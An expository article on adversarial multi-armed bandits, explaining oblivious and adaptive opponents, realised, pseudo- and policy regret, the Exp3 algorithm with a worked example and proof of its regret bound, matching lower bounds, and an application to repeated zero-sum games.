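# Non-oblivious adversarial bandits: repeated gambling against opponents that react to past play

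## The game and three ways to count regret

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. In the standard picture, a gambler faces K arms for T rounds, pulls one arm per round and sees only what that arm pays. A gambler who sticks with the best arm so far may never discover a better one, but trying other arms can mean earning less in those rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, date the study of such problems to the 1930s. The first motivation was clinical trials, where a doctor must choose which of several treatments to give the next patient.

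Most early work assumed that each arm's payoffs are drawn at random from its own fixed distribution. *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) dropped that assumption and let an opponent with unlimited computing power set every payoff. An opponent is *oblivious* if its payoffs do not depend on the gambler's picks, and *non-oblivious*, or adaptive, if it may look at the gambler's earlier picks before setting the next payoffs.

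An adaptive opponent does not have to be hostile, or even a person. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives several everyday examples. When a seller discounts a new product, people grow to like it, and more of them later buy it at full price. Software that picks articles for a news site attracts some readers and repels others, so its choices today change its future audience. In both cases, the payoff of an option depends on what the chooser did earlier.

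Since an opponent could assign the maximum loss to every arm in every round, no strategy can guarantee a low total loss. Researchers therefore measure *regret*, the gambler's loss minus the loss of the best single arm. The loss of the best single arm can be defined in several ways, and the choice matters a great deal when the opponent reacts to past play, though hardly at all when the sequence of losses is fixed in advance.

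### One round, step by step

Both sides know K and T from the start. A round then runs as follows.

1. The opponent sets a loss between 0 and 1 for every arm. It may use everything that happened in earlier rounds.
2. The gambler, who cannot see these losses, settles on a probability for each arm and draws one arm at random.
3. The gambler pays the loss of that arm and sees that one number.
4. The opponent learns which arm the gambler drew.

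Steps 1 and 2 can also happen at the same moment, as Dani and Hayes (2006) describe the game in *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, specify that, given the history, the gambler's probabilities and the opponent's losses are both settled before the gambler draws. An opponent that knows the gambler's method can therefore compute that the gambler will pick arm 3 with probability 0.62, say, and set the losses accordingly, but it cannot know whether the draw will be arm 3.

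Seeing only the loss of the chosen arm is called bandit feedback. In the *full-information* version, the gambler sees the losses of all K arms in step 3. Some papers use rewards instead of losses, with reward equal to 1 minus loss. This makes no real difference, because the 1s cancel when we subtract one total from another.

An adaptive opponent sounds like a second player who thinks between rounds, but there is a simpler way to write it down. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let only the gambler make active choices. The opponent prepares a list of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_T$ before play starts. The function $f_t$ takes all the gambler's picks up to and including round t and returns the loss for that round:

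$$\text{loss in round } t = f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

If the gambler has picked $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ so far, then the loss of arm j in round t is $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, j)$, for $j = 1, \dots, K$.

This takes no power away from the opponent. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) explain in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that a deterministic opponent with unlimited computing power can work out in advance how it will react to every possible sequence of picks. The formula can leave out past losses because the past picks determine them. The only drawback is the length of the list of reactions. With two arms and ten rounds, the full list has 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 entries.

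An oblivious opponent needs 20 entries for the same game, one per arm per round. Its functions ignore everything except the current pick:

$$f_t(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, x_t) = f_t(x'_1, \dots, x'_{t-1}, x_t) \quad \text{for all earlier picks } x \text{ and } x'.$$

One can then write the loss simply as $\ell_t(x_t)$, and the whole opponent is a table of numbers.

An opponent that tosses its own coins is equivalent to one that draws a list at random before play. The expected regret is then an average over lists, so for any given gambler, at least one list causes at least the average regret. Auer and colleagues therefore define the opponent as a deterministic rule and note that randomness would give it no extra power in the worst case. Randomness is still useful in proofs, because a single random mixture of lists can work against every gambler at once.

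### Why the gambler must randomise

Suppose the gambler's method involves no chance. The opponent, who knows the method, works out the first pick, puts a loss of 1 on that arm and 0 on all the others. It then works out what the method does after a loss of 1, charges that arm in round 2, and carries on like this to the end. The gambler loses 1 in every round, T in total. Exactly one arm costs anything in each round, so the totals of the K arms add up to T, and at least one arm must have a total of T/K or less. The regret is at least

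$$T - \frac{T}{K} = T\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

which is half of T with two arms and nine tenths of T with ten.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* presents this construction as a theorem with an easy proof. The construction works even if the gambler sees the losses of all arms after each round. It works equally well with an oblivious opponent, who can simulate the whole game beforehand and write the result into a table.

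If the gambler randomises, the opponent can no longer predict its choice by simulating it. In a single round with two arms, an opponent that assigns a loss to one arm can hit a predictable gambler every time, but a coin-tossing gambler only half the time. Over many rounds, the gambler can do much better than a plain coin toss by shifting probability towards arms that have done well. The aim is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average per round tends to zero. Randomised strategies can achieve this, and the first well-known example was Exp3, from 1995.

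This is possible because the opponent may not see the current draw. If it could, it would assign a loss to the drawn arm every time, and the gambler would do no better than one who couldn't randomize.

### Three measures of regret

The gambler's picks are $X_1, \dots, X_T$, capitalized because they are random. Below, the opponent is one fixed list of functions, so all the randomness comes from the gambler.

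*Realised regret* is the gambler's total loss minus the smallest total loss of any one arm, on the losses that actually arose:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t) \;-\; \min_{j} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}, j).$$

The benchmark for realised regret is the smallest total loss of any single arm, found by adding up each arm's column in the table of losses at the end of the game. The best arm may differ from one game to the next. Realised regret is random, so a guarantee can either limit its mean, the *expected regret*, or give a limit that it exceeds only with some small probability δ.

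*Pseudo-regret* requires the rival arm to be the same on every night:

$$\overline{R}_T = \max_{j} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}, j)\right].$$

Pseudo-regret is the gambler's largest average regret against any single arm fixed in advance, where the average is over all possible nights. It never exceeds expected regret, which compares the gambler with the best arm of each night before averaging, because that arm does at least as well on that night as any arm fixed in advance.

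Both of these keep the opponent's actual behaviour fixed when they judge another arm. The picks $X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}$ inside the comparison term are the gambler's real picks, and only the last argument changes to j. But a gambler who had played j all along would have given the opponent a different history to react to. Auer and colleagues already called the definition "a bit strange" for this reason. *Policy regret* replaces the whole history:

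$$P_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t)\right] - \min_{j} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(j, \dots, j).$$

Regret now compares the gambler's loss with the loss they would have incurred by always playing j, with the opponent reacting to that play. Arora and colleagues argue that only this version is a meaningful measure against an adaptive opponent.

The three kinds of regret can all differ even in a game with two arms and two rounds. In round 1, both arms have loss 0, so $f_1 = 0$. In round 2, the arm the gambler just played has loss 1 and the other has loss 0, so $f_2(x_1, x_2)$ is 1 if $x_2 = x_1$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the gambler chooses an arm for round 1 by a fair coin flip and plays it again in round 2 with probability 3/4.

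The gambler's expected loss is 3/4. On the losses that arose, the arm not played in round 1 always has a total loss of 0, so the expected regret is also 3/4. Pseudo-regret compares the gambler with an arm fixed in advance. Half the time, the gambler plays that arm first and the opponent then gives it a loss of 1, so its expected loss is 1/2 and the pseudo-regret is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Policy regret compares the gambler with someone who actually plays the same arm twice. That player would always lose 1, so the policy regret is 3/4 − 1 = −1/4, which means the gambler did better on average than they would have by playing any single arm throughout.

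Against an oblivious table none of this happens. The earlier picks drop out of every formula, and each comparison term becomes the plain number $\sum_t \ell_t(j)$. The mean of the realised regret, the pseudo-regret and the policy regret are then all equal to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(X_t)\right] - \min_{j} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(j).$$

Pseudo-regret and expected regret may only nearly agree when an oblivious opponent randomizes its losses. Suppose the opponent fills its table by tossing a fair coin for every entry. Every arm and every gambler then has an expected loss of 1/2 per round, so the pseudo-regret is exactly 0. But expected regret compares the gambler with the arm that turns out to have the lowest total loss. According to an exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, that arm's expected total is below T/2 by an amount of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$, which is therefore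 the expected regret of any method.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that a bound on pseudo-regret that holds for every fixed table also bounds expected regret when the opponent draws the table at random. Once drawn, the table is fixed, and the two measures are equal for a fixed table. This argument doesn't work against an adaptive opponent, where the gap between expected regret and pseudo-regret can grow large.

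Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also remark that the distinction between oblivious and non-oblivious opponents matters only if the gambler randomises, since an opponent can simulate the game against a deterministic gambler in advance. This is true for realised regret and pseudo-regret, which depend only on the losses that arise. It is not true for policy regret, which also depends on how the opponent would have reacted to picks the gambler never made.

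Most authors just write "regret", so readers have to check which quantity they mean. Auer and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use the word for pseudo-regret, Dani and Hayes for realised regret, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues for policy regret. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that two results can look contradictory simply because their definitions differ, as when one gives a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against adaptive opponents and the other a regret proportional to T.

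Theorems about ordinary regret are still useful, even though both of its forms have an awkward meaning here. Ordinary regret is sometimes the right thing to measure, for instance when the gambler's picks hardly affect the best arm's total. It also helps in analysing strategies such as Exp3, which feed estimated losses into a full-information method. Those estimates depend on earlier picks, so the inner method faces an adaptive opponent even when the casino is oblivious. Ordinary regret also uses the same comparison as an equilibrium in game theory, where no player gains by changing their own behaviour *provided the others do not react*.

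### Two arms, two rounds

The smallest game in which it makes sense to ask how much watching helps an opponent has K = 2 and T = 2, and one can solve it by hand. The measure here is expected regret, the mean of realised regret.

An oblivious opponent can force 1/2. It tosses a coin to choose an arm, charges 1 for that arm in round 1, and charges nothing in round 2. Whatever the gambler does, the expected loss is at least 1/2 while the other arm is free throughout. It cannot force more. A gambler who picks the first arm by a fair coin, stays after a loss of 0 and leaves after a loss of 1 has an expected regret of at most 1/2 against every one of the sixteen possible tables of zeros and ones. (Fractional losses do not help the opponent, if the gambler responds to a first loss of x by staying with probability 1 − x.)

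An opponent that watches past play can exploit that gambler. The gambler always stays after a loss of 0 in the first round, so the opponent gives both arms a loss of 0 and then gives a loss of 1 only to the arm just played, for a regret of 1. The gambler has to be less predictable. Let $s_0$ be the chance of staying after seeing a loss of 0, and $s_1$ the chance of staying after seeing a loss of 1. Only these two probabilities matter against the following opponent, which picks one of three plans at random.

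| Chance of the plan | Losses in round 1 | Losses in round 2 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 on both arms | 1 on the arm just played | $s_0$ |
| 1/4 | 1 on both arms | 1 on the arm not played | $1 - s_1$ |
| 1/2 | 1 on one arm, chosen by a fair coin | 1 on the same arm again | $1 + (s_1 - s_0)/2$ |

When both arms cost 0 in the first round, the gambler pays 1 only by staying with the same arm. The other arm costs 0 in total, so the regret is the chance of staying, $s_0$. When both arms cost 1 in the first round, the gambler pays that 1 and pays again only by leaving. The arm played first costs 1 in total, so the regret is the chance of leaving, $1 - s_1$.

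When one arm is bad in both rounds, the good arm costs 0 and the regret is simply what the gambler pays. Half the time the gambler starts on the bad arm, pays 1, and pays again with probability $s_1$. Half the time the gambler starts on the good arm and pays only after leaving it, with probability $1 - s_0$. The average is $\tfrac12(1 + s_1) + \tfrac12(1 - s_0)$, the entry in the table. Weighting the plans by their chances,

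$$\frac{s_0}{4} + \frac{1 - s_1}{4} + \frac12\left(1 + \frac{s_1 - s_0}{2}\right) = \frac34.$$

Both $s_0$ and $s_1$ cancel, so the expected regret is 3/4 whatever the gambler does. Staying more often after a 0 helps when one arm is consistently bad and hurts by the same amount when both arms started at 0. No opponent can force more than 3/4, because a gambler who picks the first arm with a fair coin and uses $s_0 = 3/4$ and $s_1 = 1/4$ has expected regret 3/4 against each of the three plans and no more than that against any other.

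Dani and Hayes used this same example to show that adaptive opponents are strictly stronger than oblivious ones, but they give the regret as 2/3 in the adaptive case, not 3/4, and 1/2 in the oblivious case. They report only the result of a brute-force calculation, so the source of the difference is uncertain. The answer would be 2/3 if at most one arm could cost 1 in any round. That restriction rules out the second plan. The opponent then plays the first plan with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, for a regret of $2/3 + s_1/3$, and the gambler holds it to 2/3 with $s_1 = 0$ and $s_0 = 2/3$. But their model lets every arm cost anything from 0 to 1, which gives 3/4. Their conclusion holds either way, since both figures are above 1/2.

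By contrast, the pseudo-regret against the same three-plan opponent is 0, because the gambler's expected loss and each arm's expected total loss are both 1. The policy regret is also 0 if the comparison arm is fixed before the opponent chooses its plan, because playing any single arm twice would also lose 1 on average.

The opponent's advantage from watching the gambler depends on the gambler not seeing the other arm's loss. After a loss of 0, the gambler should toss a coin if the other arm's loss was also 0 and stay put if it was 1, but does not know which happened. With full information, the gambler sees both losses and can toss a fair coin when they are equal and go to the arm with the smaller loss when they are not. This keeps the expected regret at 1/2 even against an opponent that watches every pick. Dani and Hayes cite a general theorem that, with full information, adaptive opponents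 can force no more expected regret than oblivious ones, for any number of arms and rounds.

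## The rigged casino of 1995 and the Exp3 strategy

With two arms and two rounds, the gambler can work out the best play by hand. In longer games the calculation soon becomes infeasible, so the gambler needs a general strategy that is easy to run and good enough against any opponent. When Auer and colleagues looked for one in 1995, they had network routing in mind. A computer picks one of K routes for each packet of data it sends and learns only how well that route performed. A statistical model that fits the routes' performance may be hard to find, so the researchers assumed none.

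Their opponent is the adaptive one described above, with its list of functions $f_1, \dots, f_T$. To keep the formulas short, write

$$\ell_t(j) = f_t(X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}, j)$$

for the loss of arm j in round t. Against an adaptive opponent this number is random, because it depends on the gambler's earlier draws. But those draws are already in the past when the gambler draws in round t, and by then $\ell_t(j)$ is a fixed number. The proof below depends on this.

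### How Exp3 works

Exp3 is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Exploration means trying arms to learn about them, and exploitation means playing the arm that looks best.

Exp3 builds on Hedge, a strategy that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire designed for the full-information game. Hedge keeps a running total of each arm's losses and gives the arm a weight that shrinks exponentially as the total grows. It then draws an arm with probability proportional to its weight. An arm that loses more than the others is soon drawn rarely, but its probability never reaches zero.

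With bandit feedback, the gambler cannot keep those totals because K − 1 losses stay hidden in every round. Exp3 instead runs Hedge on estimated losses. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version, every estimated total $\hat L_0(i)$ starts at 0, and round t goes as follows.

1. Give arm i the probability
$$p_t(i) = \frac{e^{-\eta \hat L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\eta \hat L_{t-1}(k)}}.$$
2. Draw an arm $X_t$ with these probabilities and pay its loss $\ell_t(X_t)$.
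3. Estimate the losses of all arms by
$$\hat\ell_t(i) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(i)/p_t(i) & \text{if } i = X_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$
4. Add the estimates to the totals: $\hat L_t(i) = \hat L_{t-1}(i) + \hat\ell_t(i)$.

The learning rate η > 0 controls how strongly the gambler reacts to each loss. The division in step 3 compensates for the losses the gambler doesn't see. If the gambler draws an arm with probability 1/5, it sees that arm's loss only one time in five on average, so each observed loss is multiplied by five.

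### Three rounds by hand

This example has two arms and η = ln 2, about 0.69. That η is too large for a long game, but it keeps the numbers simple because each unit of estimated loss halves an arm's weight. The opponent puts a loss of 1 on arm 1 in the first round, and afterwards on the arm the gambler played in the previous round. The other arm always has a loss of 0. The gambler happens to draw arm 1, then arm 2 twice.

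| Round | Probabilities of arms 1 and 2 | True losses | Arm drawn | Estimated losses | Weights after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.25 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.25 | 0.25 and 0.42 |

In round 1 the gambler loses 1 on arm 1, which had probability 1/2, so the estimated loss is 2 and the arm's weight drops to a quarter. The probabilities become 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for arm 1 and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for arm 2. In round 2 the gambler loses nothing, so the probabilities stay the same. In round 3 the gambler loses 1 on arm 2, and the estimated loss is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The gambler enters round 4 with probabilities of about 0.37 and 0.63.

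Exp3's estimates are nearly always wrong in any single round but right on average. In round 2, for example, arm 1 cost 1, but its estimate is 0 because the gambler drew a different arm. The gambler had one chance in five of drawing arm 1, and the estimate would then have been 1/0.2 = 5. The average estimate is therefore 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, which is the arm's actual cost.

The estimate is still correct on average when the opponent reacts to past draws. Arm 2 had a loss of 1 in round 3 only because the gambler had drawn it in round 2. If the gambler had drawn arm 1 instead, the opponent would have assigned the loss to arm 1 again. The loss of arm 2 in round 3 therefore depended on the random draw in round 2, but it was fixed before the draw in round 3. Averaged over the round 3 draw alone, the estimate for arm 2 is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the true loss.

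### Proof of the bound

If the gambler runs Exp3 with $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln K / (KT)}$, then against every opponent, oblivious or adaptive,

$$\overline{R}_T \le \sqrt{2KT \ln K}.$$

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove this along with a version in which η changes over time. For a fixed η there is a shorter argument. It follows the pattern of a proof that Bubeck, in *Tutorial on Bandits Games*, fits on one slide for the full-information game. The idea is to track the total weight of all arms,

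$$W_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-\eta \hat L_{t-1}(i)}, \qquad W_1 = K,$$

and to bound its final value from both sides.

**Step 1: a lower bound.** Fix an arm j before the game. The total weight is at least the weight of arm j alone, so

$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \ge -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat\ell_t(j) - \ln K.$$

**Step 2: an upper bound.** In each round, the weight of arm i shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(i)}$. Since $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for every $x \ge 0$,

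$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_{i} p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \hat\ell_t(i)} \le 1 - \eta \sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i) + \frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i)^2.$$

Now take logarithms, use $\ln(1+u) \le u$, and add up the rounds:

$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \le -\eta \sum_t \sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_t\sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i)^2.$$

**Step 3: simplify the sums.** Only the drawn arm has a non-zero estimate, and its probability cancels:

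$$\sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i) = \ell_t(X_t), \qquad \sum_i p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i)^2 = \frac{\ell_t(X_t)^2}{p_t(X_t)} \le \frac{1}{p_t(X_t)}.$$

Putting the two bounds together and dividing by η gives

$$\sum_{t} \ell_t(X_t) - \sum_{t} \hat\ell_t(j) \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{t} \frac{1}{p_t(X_t)}.$$

We have not taken any averages yet, so the inequality holds in every possible run of the game, however the losses arose. The first sum is the gambler's actual loss, but the second contains estimates, which we still have to replace with true losses.

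**Step 4: average over the draws.** *This is the line where an adaptive opponent could do harm.* Given the history $X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\ell_t(j) \mid X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}\right] = p_t(j) \cdot \frac{\ell_t(j)}{p_t(j)} + \bigl(1 - p_t(j)\bigr) \cdot 0 = \ell_t(j).$$

The opponent may have used the whole history to choose $\ell_t(j)$, and may even have computed $p_t(j)$ first. Neither matters, because once the history is given both are fixed numbers and only the draw $X_t$ is random. The estimate is therefore unbiased after every history separately. Averaging over histories, the expected total of the estimates equals the expected total of the true losses of arm j. In the same way,

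$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p_t(X_t)} \,\Big|\, X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}\right] = \sum_{i} p_t(i) \cdot \frac{1}{p_t(i)} = K.$$

**Step 5: choose η.** What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \ell_t(X_t) - \sum_t \ell_t(j)\right] \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}.$$

A small η makes the first term large because the gambler learns slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because the gambler overreacts to noisy estimates. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, where each is $\sqrt{KT \ln K/2}$ and their sum is $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$. This bound holds for every j, so it also bounds the pseudo-regret.

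Step 4 also shows why the opponent must not see the current draw. If it could, it might assign a loss of 1 to the drawn arm and 0 to the rest. The estimate for arm j would then average $p_t(j) \times 1/p_t(j) = 1$, while the arm's true loss would average only $p_t(j)$. The estimates would be too high for every arm, so the gambler would compare its losses with the wrong totals.

The proof covers pseudo-regret, not expected regret, because it must fix arm j before averaging over the draws. Against an adaptive opponent, the best arm in hindsight can depend on those draws, and the estimates for an arm chosen afterwards need not be correct on average.

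### What the bound amounts to

With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, η is about 0.0021 and the bound is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 10 \times 100{,}000 \times \ln 10} \approx 2{,}146,$$

or about 0.02 per round. If the best arm costs 40,000 in total on average, the gambler should expect to pay no more than 42,146.

A gambler who sees all the losses can do much better. Bubeck gives a bound of $\sqrt{T \ln K/2}$ for Hedge, about 339 in this example. Bandit feedback multiplies this bound by $2\sqrt K$, or about 6.3 with ten arms. Most of the increase comes from the second sum in step 3. True losses lie between 0 and 1, so their squares are at most 1, but the squared estimates contribute up to K per round on average.

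The gambler also has to know T to set η. A gambler who doesn't know when the game will end can instead use $\eta_t = \sqrt{\ln K/(Kt)}$ in round t. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of $2\sqrt{KT \ln K}$ for this version, which is about 3,035 here.

### Forced exploration

The original Exp3 works with rewards, and it has an extra ingredient. In the form that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, settled on, the gambler draws arm i with probability

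$$p_t(i) = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_t(i)}{\sum_k w_t(k)} + \frac{\gamma}{K},$$

where $w_t(i)$ is a weight that *grows* exponentially with the arm's estimated total reward. With probability γ, then, the gambler ignores the weights and picks any arm at random. For 10 arms and 100,000 rounds their formula gives γ ≈ 0.012, or about one round in 86.

Exp3 needs random picks because a good arm may start badly. An arm's estimated reward is 0, the lowest possible, in any round when the gambler doesn't draw it, while every reward from the favourite arm makes the favourite more likely to be drawn again. Without the random picks, the neglected arm could start paying well and the gambler might not notice for a very long time. The random picks guarantee that each arm has a probability of at least γ/K.

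With losses the opposite happens. An arm that the gambler doesn't draw has an estimated loss of 0, the best possible, and a loss on the favourite can only make it less likely to be drawn. As the favourite's losses add up, the neglected arms become more likely again without forced picks. The algebra differs too. The inequality in step 2 holds for every $x \ge 0$, so the loss estimates can be arbitrarily large. The corresponding inequality for rewards, $e^x \le 1 + x + (e-2)x^2$, needs $x \le 1$, so the reward estimates must not grow too large, and the forced picks keep them below K/γ.

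Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Gilles Stoltz with observing that Exp3 doesn't need forced exploration. Forced exploration is still useful elsewhere, for instance in Exp3.P, a variant designed to keep regret low with high probability and not just on average.

The 2002 bound for the version with rewards is $2.63\sqrt{gK\ln K}$, where g is any number known in advance to be at least the best arm's total reward. With g = T this is about 3,990 in the running example, worse than 2,146. The bound is smaller when rewards are rare. If the arms are ten advertisements and even the best would get only 1,000 clicks in 100,000 showings, then g = 1,000 and the bound is about 400. A gambler who doesn't know a suitable g can start with a low guess and restart Exp3 with a guess four times as high whenever the estimated rewards outgrow it. Auer and colleagues show that this multiplies the bound by only a constant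 factor and adds some terms that do not grow with T.

### From $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$

The first version of the theorem was much weaker. In 1995 Auer and colleagues proved a pseudo-regret of at most

$$3\left(\frac{K \ln K}{2}\right)^{1/3} T^{2/3},$$

which is about 14,600 for 10 arms and 100,000 rounds. Seven years later they had the rate $\sqrt T$. The change matters most when the gambler wants a small regret per round. To guarantee an average of 0.01 with ten arms, the 1995 bound requires about 311 million rounds. The bound $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ requires about 461,000.

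The strategy hardly changed, since the 2002 rule for updating the weights is the 1995 rule with one parameter set to e − 1, but the analysis improved. The 1995 proof scales the estimates down to lie between 0 and 1 and then applies a general guarantee for Hedge, which must hold even if estimates are near 1 round after round. Huge estimates are actually rare, because they arise only when the strategy draws an unlikely arm. The 2002 proof uses this fact, much as step 4 does when the probabilities cancel in the average of $1/p_t(X_t)$.

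### No strategy can do much better

Auer and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any number of arms K ≥ 2, any T and any strategy, there are losses that cause an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\min\left\{\sqrt{KT},\, T\right\}.$$

The opponent in the proof ignores the gambler's choices. Before the game, it picks one arm at random to be the good arm. In every round, the good arm gives a loss of 1 with probability 1/2 − ε and no loss otherwise, while every other arm gives a loss of 1 with probability 1/2. Auer and colleagues choose ε just small enough that the gambler cannot find the good arm in time. For K arms and T ≥ K rounds, they use $\varepsilon = \frac14\sqrt{K/T}$, which is 0.0025 for 10 arms and 100,000 rounds.

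A gambler who divides the rounds evenly draws each arm 10,000 times. An ordinary arm then costs 5,000 on average, give or take 50 by chance. The good arm costs 4,975 on average, and chance variation of 50 can easily hide a difference of 25.

To make this precise, the proof compares the game with one in which all arms are ordinary. There the K arms share T draws, so an arm gets T/K of them on average. Now make one arm slightly better. The gambler can respond only through the losses it sees, and these look almost the same as before. Using a standard inequality from information theory, Auer and colleagues show that the expected number of draws of the good arm, averaged over which arm is good, is at most

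$$\frac{T}{K} + \frac{T}{2}\sqrt{\frac{T}{K}\ln\frac{1}{1-4\varepsilon^2}}.$$

In the example this is 10,000 + 25,000 = 35,000 rounds. In the other 65,000 rounds the gambler pays an average of 0.0025 more than necessary, so the regret is about 162. The simplified bound with the factor 1/20 gives 50.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the same lower bound for pseudo-regret, so even an opponent that ignores the gambler can force a pseudo-regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Exp3 limits pseudo-regret to $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ even against an opponent that watches every pick. Watching can therefore increase the pseudo-regret an opponent can force by at most a constant factor times $\sqrt{\ln K}$. Jean-Yves Audibert and Bubeck later removed the logarithm by using weights that fall off as a power of the estimated loss rather than exponentially. According to Bubeck's tutorial, one such strategy has a pseudo-regret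 of at most $2\sqrt{2KT}$, which is smaller than Exp3's bound only if there are at least 55 arms ($\ln K > 4$).

The lower bound does not contradict an older result by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, who achieved a regret of order ln T for arms with fixed payoff distributions. Lai and Robbins fix the distributions first and then let T grow, so any difference between two arms eventually shows. Here the opponent knows T and makes the difference smaller when the game is longer.

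### An answer to the "strange" definition: the unknown game

Pseudo-regret keeps the opponent's behaviour fixed, so a low value is not obviously useful against an adaptive opponent. Auer and colleagues answered this doubt about their definition with an application that uses the comparison with a fixed arm only as a step towards a goal that clearly matters.

The application is a repeated zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. In each round, the gambler picks a row i of a matrix M and the opponent picks a column y at the same time, and the gambler pays the opponent M(i, y), a number between 0 and 1. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such game has a *value* v. The gambler has a mixture of rows $p^*$ that loses at most v per round on average against every column, and the opponent has a mixture of columns against which every row loses at least v on average.

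A gambler who knows the matrix can compute $p^*$ by linear programming and play it in every round. Auer and colleagues consider a gambler who knows only the number of rows and the range of the entries, and never sees which column the opponent picked. The opponent knows the matrix, the gambler's strategy and all past picks.

To the gambler this is a bandit problem with the rows as arms. If the opponent picks column $y_t$ in round t, the loss of row i is $\ell_t(i) = M(i, y_t)$. Suppose the gambler's pseudo-regret is at most R. Then

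$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t M(X_t, y_t)\right] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t M(i, y_t)\right] + R \le \sum_i p^*(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t M(i, y_t)\right] + R.$$

The first inequality is the definition of pseudo-regret, and the second holds because a minimum is never more than a weighted average. The right-hand side equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_i p^*(i) M(i, y_t)\right] + R \le vT + R,$$

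since $p^*$ loses at most v on average against any column, including whichever one the opponent chose in round t. With Exp3, the gambler's expected loss per round is therefore at most

$$v + \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln K}{T}}.$$

The comparison with a fixed row uses the columns the opponent actually played, and $p^*$ is safe against those columns whatever the opponent's reason for choosing them. So it doesn't matter what the opponent would have done against another gambler. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of columns, which can be infinite under suitable assumptions. Auer and colleagues suggest Exp3 as an alternative to linear programming when the matrix is known but very large and its entries are small.

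### A two-by-two example

In this game the entries are the gambler's losses.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1/2 |

A gambler who plays Top with probability p loses p on average against Left and (1 − p)/2 against Right. Both losses equal 1/3 when p = 1/3. The opponent can force an average loss of 1/3 by playing Left one third of the time, so the value is v = 1/3.

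Suppose a gambler who has never seen this table runs Exp3 for 100,000 rounds. With K = 2, the pseudo-regret is at most about 527, so the expected loss is at most 33,333 + 527 = 33,860. Suppose also that the opponent knows everything except the current draw and always picks the column with the higher expected loss under the gambler's current probabilities. The expected loss is then at least 1/3 per round, since p and (1 − p)/2 cannot both be below 1/3. Against this opponent, the gambler's total expected loss is therefore between 33,333 and 33,860.

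Against the same opponent, someone who always played Top would face Left every time and lose 100,000. Someone who always played Bottom would face Right every time and lose 50,000. Exp3's policy regret is therefore −16,140 or lower, an advantage too large to infer from the pseudo-regret bound of 527.

Exp3 also does well against a weak opponent. If the opponent plays Left in every round, Bottom loses nothing, and a gambler running Exp3 loses at most 527 on average over the whole game. A gambler who knows the matrix and sticks to the safe mixture $p^*$ still loses 1/3 per round against this opponent, or 33,333 in total.

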